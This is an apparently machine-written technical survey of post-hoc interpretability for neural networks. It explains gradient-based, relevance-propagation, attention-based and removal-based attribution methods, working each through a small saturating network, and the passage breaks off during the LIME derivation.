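# Feature attribution, decision boundary analysis and concept extraction: explaining neural networks after training

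## What post-hoc interpretability asks of a trained network

Post-hoc interpretability is the study of how to explain a trained neural network's outputs in terms people can follow. A researcher leaves the network's weights unchanged and computes something extra, such as a score for each pixel of a photograph, or a nearby input that would have received a different answer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished this work from attempts to make the model itself transparent, and noted that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without showing how the model works.

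People want explanations of trained networks because test accuracy doesn't measure everything that matters. Lipton retells a medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model for triage would have given them less care. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. A machine that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need to be explained, but a classifier for loan applications probably does, since nobody has a complete formula for fairness.

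Circuit analysis and the design of interpretable models have the same motive as post-hoc interpretability. Circuit analysts also study trained networks, but they try to identify the internal components that compute a behaviour and confirm their role by intervening on them. Designers of interpretable models build the explanation in from the start. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines such models as ones whose interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation and change the output when changed.

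### Activations, logits, gradients, baselines and boundaries

A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), for instance the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b and applies a simple nonlinear step. A common choice for that step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector that comes out is the layer's activation:

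h = ReLU(W·x + b)

The last layer turns the final activation into one raw score for each class, called a logit:

zₖ = vₖ·h + cₖ

Here vₖ and cₖ are the weights and the constant for class k, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A language model has the same general form, with one class for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

Many networks convert the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Explanations of a logit and of a probability can differ. With logits of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 88%. If the second logit drops to −3, the first class rises to 99%, although its own logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason when generating images to represent a class.

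The gradient collects the slopes of a logit, one for each input:

∇zₖ(x) = (∂zₖ/∂x₁, …, ∂zₖ/∂xₙ)

An entry of 3 in the gradient means that a tiny increase in that input raises the logit by about three times as much. In a linear model, these slopes are the weights, and they are the same everywhere. In a deep network they change from input to input, so Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient as a local substitute for the weights. Close to x, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient's entries as its weights. The range over which this holds depends on the network, and the slopes can be quite different after a large step.

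A contribution also needs something to compare with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an event on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it. They represent absence by a reference input x′, the baseline, which for object recognition is an all-black image. If f is the logit of interest, the quantity to explain is

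f(x) − f(x′)

Attributions that add up to exactly this difference have a property called completeness. Choosing a baseline takes some judgement. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used all zeros for handwritten digits, where zero is the background. DNA has no blank letter, so there they used the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. Other common choices are the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a review of the methods that all of them rely on such assumptions, and that scores have meaning only relative to those assumptions.

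The last term concerns where answers change. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions with one label each, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. Between classes 1 and 2 it consists of the inputs that satisfy

z₁(x) = z₂(x)

with no other logit higher.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs and a single ReLU unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 2·x₂) = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂)

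The two forms agree. When x₁ + 2·x₂ is below 1, the unit outputs 1 − x₁ − 2·x₂, so f = x₁ + 2·x₂. When the sum is 1 or more, the unit outputs 0, so f = 1. The function behaves like a fire alarm with two smoke detectors, the second twice as sensitive as the first. The alarm gets louder with the smoke until it reaches full volume, after which more smoke makes no difference.

The network outputs "yes" when f exceeds 0.5. The logit of "yes" is f and the logit of "no" is the constant 0.5, so the decision boundary is the line x₁ + 2·x₂ = 0.5. The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

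| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + 2·x₂ | Activation of the ReLU unit | f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (1, 1), the input to explain | 3 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The difference to explain is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, and either input alone produces all of it. Setting only x₁ or only x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are 0.

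Researchers call this saturation, and they have long used small saturating networks to expose weaknesses in explanation methods. Sundararajan and colleagues use one with a single input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and Shrikumar and colleagues use one with two equally weighted inputs. Because the weights here are unequal, methods can also disagree over whether x₂ deserves more credit than x₁. The function is fully known and fits on one line, so any dispute about how to explain it must come from the explanation methods.

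### Three questions

*Which inputs drove this output?* Feature attribution methods score each input feature for its contribution. In the example, they must divide the 1 between x₁ and x₂, and it is not obvious how, since neither input in particular was necessary for the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the wider field, stress that such scores identify influential inputs but do not show how the network processes them.

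*Where would the output change?* To answer this, the researcher studies how far away the decision boundary is, in which direction it lies, and what shape it has. In the example, the researcher would work out how far (1, 1) must move before the answer becomes "no". Telling a loan applicant what income would have been enough also answers this type of question, and is called a counterfactual explanation.

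*Does a layer encode a concept people can name?* Attribution may show that the pixels on a zebra's flank mattered most without showing whether the network picked up on the stripes, the colour or the outline. To look for stripes, a researcher can collect a layer's activations for striped and unstriped images and test whether a simple rule separates them. In the small network, the only internal activation is the ReLU unit's, so the question is whether it encodes "x₁ is on". Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it, but they observe that most research deals with concepts people can name. They also warn that finding a concept in the activations is not evidence that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation to see whether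 the output changes too.

### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers the model's behaviour on one input, or inputs close to it, while a global explanation covers its behaviour on all inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a rejected loan applicant, who wants the reasons for one decision, with a scientist studying galaxy formation, who wants to know the key features in general. They suggest that global explanations suit science and the search for bias, and that local explanations suit justifying a particular decision.

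Explanations of individual predictions can differ from a summary of the whole model, even with simple data. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others, using four measurements of each flower. Their local explanations distinguished *setosa* from *versicolor* by its smaller petals, and *virginica* by its larger ones. Averaging these opposite directions into a single summary would partly cancel them out and make petal size look less important than it is for either species.

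The small network shows another difference between local and global explanations. Suppose each input can only be 0 or 1, and call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing their values determines the output whatever the other inputs are. At (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are each sufficient alone, so this decision has two equally good minimal explanations. For the whole function, only the two inputs together are sufficient, because when either one is 0 the output depends on the other. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows more generally that global explanations based on sufficiency are unique, while the number of local ones can grow exponentially. Someone who receives one local explanation may therefore be seeing one of many, with no sign that the others exist.

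Researchers build global explanations from local ones. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of SpRAy, which groups the attribution maps of many images by similarity. A group with an unexpected pattern can reveal that the model relies on something irrelevant across a whole class of images. An analyst who saw the pattern in only one map might dismiss it as an oddity.

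### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For the small network, "the answer was yes because both inputs were on" sounds reasonable, but it wrongly suggests that both had to be on.

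Jacovi and Goldberg worry mainly about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They argue that human approval cannot be the test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject better performance by users as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

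In an early study, Baehrens and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, and reported that the explanations matched what chemists know about toxic groups of atoms. The match is encouraging, but it tests the model and the explanation method together. If the model had learned a bad shortcut, a faithful explanation would have disagreed with the chemists. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar point with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where some of the attribution falls on the leaf. A test that rewards only pixels on the butterfly would count this as an error, although the model may well have used the leaf.

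Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach. Any explanation simple enough for people to understand leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space, and to stop rejecting a method because of one counterexample. Faithfulness is also not enough. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of current explainability research, observe that an explanation can be correct but too coarse to help. For example, "The output depends on both inputs" is true of the small network but doesn't explain what happened at (1, 1).

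### From gradients of classifiers to language models

In 2009, most methods ranked input features for an entire dataset. Baehrens and colleagues wrote that year that decision trees were the only classifiers that gave reasons for individual cases, and they proposed using the gradient of the class probability to explain any classifier. If a classifier produced no probabilities, they fitted a smooth approximation to it and used the gradient of that.

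Deep image classifiers made the problem much larger in scale. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues computed gradients for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs and displayed them as maps of the influential pixels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Several of the best-known attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, followed in 2016 and 2017.

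Barez and colleagues trace work on activations back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks can learn units with a recognisable meaning. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers trained many small classifiers, called probes, to test whether activations held information such as parts of speech or sentence length. A similar method for named concepts in image networks appeared in 2018.

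Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, compute attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others. Some researchers at first read these weights as explanations of the model's output, but by 2019 others had cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that even a model described as inherently interpretable must pass the same tests of faithfulness as any other. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further shift in language research from scoring input words towards reconstructing the model's internal workings. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of learned directions, worked on models with billions of parameters.

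Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% with feature attribution. These percentages are approximate, since the model's classifications matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 checks. The researchers add that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for explaining language models.

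## Attribution by gradients and backward relevance rules

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time until it reaches the first layer. Extending this pass one step further, to the input, gives the gradient of a logit with respect to every pixel or word at once. Many attribution methods reuse this pass, either unchanged or with new rules for the nonlinear steps.

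### Slopes at the input

The simplest method takes the gradient itself as the list of scores:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Simonyan and colleagues turned gradients into a picture by giving each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its red, green and blue values.

On the small network f = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂), the gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0) because the output is already capped at 1 and small changes to either input don't affect it. The gradient is correct about small changes, but using it as an attribution score gives both inputs zero, even though together they produce the output.

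Multiplying each slope by its input brings the method closer to a contribution:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. An investor puts $100,000 (x₁) into the first and $1,000 (x₂) into the second, and will have 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ in ten years. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives each investment's contribution to the final capital, which is $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second.

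Gradient × input still gives (0, 0) at (1, 1), and its scores can jump. At (0.3, 0.3) the small network's slopes are (1, 2), so the scores are 0.3 and 0.6. At (0.4, 0.4) the alarm is slightly louder, but both scores drop to 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues also point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that a pixel with value 0 always gets a score of 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

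Their own method addresses the speckled look of gradient maps. It adds random noise εₖ to the image n times and averages the gradients:

R = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

To show why averaging might help, Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and tracked the slopes for one pixel. The slopes fluctuated sharply while the classification stayed correct, so a local average may mean more than the value at one point. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They inspected 200 random images and found the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients, but they judged this by eye, and a more coherent map isn't necessarily more faithful. SmoothGrad also doesn't solve saturation. With noise of 20% on each input, x₁ + 2·x₂ would have to fall from 3 to below 1 for the gradient to be nonzero. That is a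 drop of more than four standard deviations, so the gradients from 50 samples would almost always average to (0, 0).

### Filtering the backward signal

Other methods change what happens at each ReLU on the way back. Let u be the input the ReLU received during the forward pass and R the signal arriving from the layer above. The formulas in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) amount to the following rules:

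- Gradient: pass R on if u > 0, otherwise pass on 0.
- Deconvnet, the method of Zeiler and Fergus: pass R on if R > 0.
- Guided Backpropagation: pass R on only if u > 0 and R > 0.

Guided Backpropagation produces sharp maps, but *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, states that it does not compute a true gradient. Discarding negative signals can also hide an input's real influence. In the small network, the output is 1 minus the ReLU unit, so the backward signal reaching the unit is always −1, and both deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation discard it. They return (0, 0) for every input, even when the input is (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 2) and more smoke would make the alarm louder.

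Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had a different complaint: in a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation drew nearly the same map for either class. Their alternative works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record each filter's response in a grid called a feature map. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the class logit over each map's Z positions, and uses the averages as weights:

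αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

The final ReLU keeps only regions that support the class. In VGG, a standard image classifier of the time, the resulting 14 × 14 grid is fine enough to locate the cat but too coarse to show its stripes. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged grid by the Guided Backpropagation map. Shrikumar and colleagues object that the product has the same flaw as Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative signals.

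Selvaraju and colleagues also drew boxes around the regions Grad-CAM highlighted. The boxes failed to locate the object in 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes from plain gradients on the same network. This tests only location. Grad-CAM also did better than Guided Backpropagation on tests that randomize a network's weights, which assess faithfulness more directly.

### Passing relevance backwards

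Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same in every layer, so that the scores of the inputs add up to f(x). Their basic rule gives neuron i a share of neuron k's relevance in proportion to what i sent to k during the forward pass:

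Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢ·wᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕ·wₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Conservation alone doesn't determine the attribution. Bach and colleagues constructed a rule that satisfies it but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count as evidence against a class. Constants can also take relevance away from the inputs. At (1, 1) the small network computes 1 − 0, where the 0 comes from the ReLU unit. The constant 1 receives all the relevance, and the inputs get (0, 0).

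DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a baseline instead. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron changed. At a nonlinear step from u to y, it replaces the slope with the ratio of the changes:

m = Δy / Δu

For the small network with baseline (0, 0), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0, so m = (−1)/(−3) = 1/3. Multiplying back through the weights gives x₁ a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3. The slope at (1, 1) is zero, but the ratio is not, because the baseline lies outside the flat region.

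### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Integrated Gradients gets past the flat region by collecting slopes along the way. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient over the whole journey:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where x₁ + 2·x₂ = 3α. The slopes are (1, 2) until α reaches 1/3 and (0, 0) afterwards, so they average 1/3 and 2/3. These sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at the two endpoints. In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, and they recommend checking the total against the difference in outputs and adding steps if the error is too large.

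They chose the method by listing properties it should have, because experiments test the model and the attribution method together.

*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), so it rules out scores such as (0, 0) when the output has changed by 1.

*Sensitivity* requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score. The gradient violates this at (0, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where changing x₂ alone takes the alarm from silent to full volume but the slope with respect to x₂ is 0. Guided Backpropagation and deconvnet also violate it. Any complete method satisfies it, since it must assign the whole output difference to the one feature that changed.

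*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two agree on every input. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The chain rule holds for true gradients but not in general for ratios of finite changes, so DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how the network splits the calculation into steps. LRP has the same weakness. SmoothGrad passes this test, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, because it uses only true gradients.

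Integrating gradients along any path from baseline to input that never reverses direction satisfies all three axioms, but different paths can give different scores. If smoke reaches the first detector before the second, the path from (0, 0) runs through (1, 0) and x₁ gets all the credit, so the scores are (1, 0). The opposite order gives (0, 1), and averaging the two gives (1/2, 1/2), the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play interchangeable roles. They concede that the choice between it and an average over orders is "somewhat subjective". For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits only x₁, while the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. The axioms also don't guarantee a useful explanation, since a later theorem shows that complete and linear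 methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model.

### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues proved that several of these methods perform the same backward pass and differ only in the slope they use at each nonlinear step. The table shows these slopes for the small network's ReLU, whose input is u = −2 at (1, 1) and u′ = 1 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Slope used at the ReLU | Value | Scores at (1, 1) |
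|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | ReLU′(u) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| ε-LRP | ReLU(u) / u | 0 | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT | (ReLU(u) − ReLU(u′)) / (u − u′) | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Integrated Gradients | average of ReLU′ along the path | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) |

For a ReLU, the ratio ReLU(u)/u is 1 when u is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore gradient × input, apart from the effect of ε, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had also shown. This means ε-LRP does not avoid saturation in these networks, although Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that do.

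ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no added constants and each nonlinear step maps 0 to 0. In a ReLU network without constants, doubling the input doubles the output. The slopes are then the same all along the line from zero, and all four methods agree. They also agree on any linear model.

DeepLIFT is equivalent to Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time, according to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021). The two methods can give different attributions over a whole network, although Ancona and colleagues found them highly correlated in most of their tests. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies activations together, where DeepLIFT did not satisfy completeness. If a network averages each of its last feature maps and feeds the averages straight into the output layer, Grad-CAM reduces to class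 activation mapping, an older method that uses the output weights directly.

These results matter when someone runs several methods and treats their agreement as confirmation. Gradient × input and ε-LRP are equivalent in a ReLU network, so the fact that both highlight the same pixels does not confirm the explanation.

### Choosing a baseline and a path

With (0, 1) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) for the input (1, 1), which earlier received (1/3, 2/3), because the alarm is already at full volume at every point (α, 1) on the new path. Both attributions are correct. The new one shows that the first detector adds nothing when the second is already full of smoke.

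For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. A score near zero is not enough on its own, because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and an attribution measured from that photograph would include traces of the alteration. Black and random noise both meet the two conditions, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that black gives cleaner edges. But with a black baseline, (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero wherever the photograph is black, so the black ball gets no score here either. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and in some cases averaging over several baselines.

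Text has no obvious neutral input to use as a baseline. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and the usual baseline sets all embeddings to zero, although no real sentence looks like that. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. With this baseline, they found that a question classifier had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, they found that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture.

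Sarpong and Commey list further options for the baseline, such as a paraphrase of the sentence, and for the path, which can adapt to the model, pass through progressively less blurred images or follow a generative model. Each of these choices can change the attribution. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, partly because users ordinarily don't know the right attribution and so have no criterion for tuning the baseline.

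Integrated Gradients at least makes its baseline explicit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the method's scores stay the same if a researcher rescales the input and baseline and adjusts the model to match. Switching a temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit would therefore not affect Integrated Gradients, but it would change gradient × input, which implicitly treats zero degrees as "no temperature".

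### Attention weights and attention layers

In each attention layer, a transformer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others and turns the results into weights that sum to 1, using the same softmax step that converts logits to probabilities. The output is a weighted sum of the values:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)

O = A·V

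The matrix A holds the attention weights, and d is the length of a key. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2019 Jain and Wallace challenged the reading of these weights as shares of credit, such as 90% for a word with a weight of 0.9, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with conditions under which the weights can be informative.

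There are strong reasons not to read attention weights simply as contributions. A weight does not measure the value it multiplies: a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 adds 0.5. Information also travels through other layers and through connections that skip attention entirely. You et al. cite evidence that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed, hard-coded attention patterns, which suggests that much of the computation happens elsewhere. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to trace longer routes, but it still ignores the values. The weights are also the same whichever output one wants to explain. A weight of zero does show that no value passed directly between those two tokens at that point, so attention is better evidence about possible routes than about contributions.

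LRP can take the values into account, but it needs a rule for the product A·V. The CP-LRP variant treats the attention weights A as constants and sends all the relevance through the values V. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between A and V, then passes A's half through the softmax to the queries and keys. A word may matter mainly because it steers attention towards another word, and AttnLRP is meant to capture this influence, which CP-LRP misses.

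The half-and-half rule can give different scores for the same product depending on how its factors are grouped. You et al. illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The rule gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 when they are grouped as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when they are grouped as 2 × (3 × 4). You et al. then trained two attention networks without softmax on handwritten digits. The networks shared weights and computed the same function, but multiplied in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79, while Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both.

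The same researchers tested four methods on BERT-base, a 12-layer model from 2018, using short film reviews (SST) and longer ones (IMDb). They measured each method's correlation with leave-one-out scores, which are the drop in the logit when one word is masked. They also removed words in order of relevance. The "removal gap" compares removing the least relevant words first with removing the most relevant first, and a larger gap is better.

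| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Both forms of LRP clearly beat attention rollout. On SST, CP-LRP matches leave-one-out much more closely, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap, so which is better depends on the test. You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's shortfall to the softmax rule, because skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. However, leave-one-out, the standard they compare against, can miss credit that inputs share. At (1, 1) in the small network, removing either input alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives (0, 0), and a method that correctly finds the shared credit would look wrong.

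Implementing such rules used to require rewriting the backward step for each type of layer. Arras and colleagues show that both variants can be computed as a modified gradient × input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of basic operations that deep learning software already builds to compute gradients, so it does not depend on one architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes also assigning relevance to a token's position in the sequence.

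### Answers of many tokens

Explaining a classifier's prediction means explaining one logit, but a language model generates its answer token by token, with a new set of logits for each token. For each generated token, gradient × input scores a prompt token by multiplying its embedding by the gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the products.

The most detailed approach attributes every answer token separately. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for an English–German translation system, where "Morgen" drew its score mostly from "morning". The system was so nonlinear that they needed 100 to 1,000 steps for each integral. For a long answer this produces a large table that few people would read, so researchers also explain the answer as a whole through its log-probability:

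log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* evaluates attribution methods on six language models, with a given prompt and a fixed response. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so whole-answer scores from gradient × input or Integrated Gradients are the sums of the scores for each answer token. A prompt word that makes one answer token more likely and another less likely may therefore have a total score near zero, even though it affects both. Fixing the response also leaves out indirect influence. If a prompt word determined the first half of a name, and the first half made the second half inevitable, the word gets little credit for the second half.

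A third option is to explain a choice between two continuations. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference between the logits of two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". Words that support both forms equally cancel out. The attribution can be checked against grammar, because the subject should determine the verb form. They apply this test to BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.

Most comparisons on newer models come from papers that propose their own method. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests token attribution on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using factual recall, reading comprehension and film reviews. Its method outperformed gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and several attention-based methods on all three. *DMDIntel* (2026) masks the highest-scoring tokens and ranks its own method first or second throughout. It criticizes Integrated Gradients for focusing on a few toxic keywords in a hate-speech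 task, even though masking those keywords sharply reduced accuracy. If the model relies on only a few keywords, a faithful attribution should list only those.

Researchers who study a model's internal components now apply the same formulas to activations instead of words. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that attribution patching, a popular technique in that field, is the same as gradient × input and equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a single step, so it has the same problem with saturation. The paper also cites evidence that a version of LRP effectively finds individual neurons that influence a language model's output on various tasks.

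## Attribution by removing or replacing inputs

Removal methods take away part of a network's input, run the network again and record how much the output changes. They only require running the network, whereas gradient methods require its weights and measure the effect of tiny changes to the input. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values are all removal methods, but they remove different combinations of parts and use different formulas to turn the new outputs into scores.

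### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion replaces one part of the input at a time and scores it by how far the output falls:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

For images, the part removed or replaced is usually a square patch. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving a grey square across the photograph in fixed steps and recording the change at each position as one point of a heat map. A 20 × 20 grid takes 401 runs, including one on the original photograph.

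One photograph in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* shows a Pomeranian and a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so the strongest activation did not identify the most important part of the image.

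Like leave-one-out, which masks words one at a time, occlusion fails when one part of the input can substitute for another. For the small network f = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂) at (1, 1), both methods give attributions of (0, 0), because setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. Similarly, covering one dog in a photograph of two may not change the output, because the other dog is still visible.

Another problem is that a photograph with a grey square pasted over it is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. The score may drop because the dog's face is missing, or because the network reacts oddly to a flat grey patch with sharp edges. Some researchers fill the square with random pixels instead, but these are unnatural too. Comparing several fillings at least shows how much of the heat map depends on the choice of filling.

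### LIME and the width of its kernel

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many parts at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts people can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels called superpixels. Write 1 for a part that is present and 0 for one that is missing.
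2. Draw random combinations of present and missing parts. Delete the missing words or grey out the missing superpixels, and run the model on each result.
3. Weight each sample z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that uses at most K parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

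The user chooses how many times to run the model. With 5,000 runs, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

The small network has only four combinations, so LIME can use them all. Let each missing input multiply a sample's weight by w. Then (1, 1) has weight 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have weight w, and (0, 0) has weight w². The linear model that best fits the outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0 is

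g(z₁, z₂) = 1/(1 + w)² + w/(1 + w) · (z₁ + z₂)

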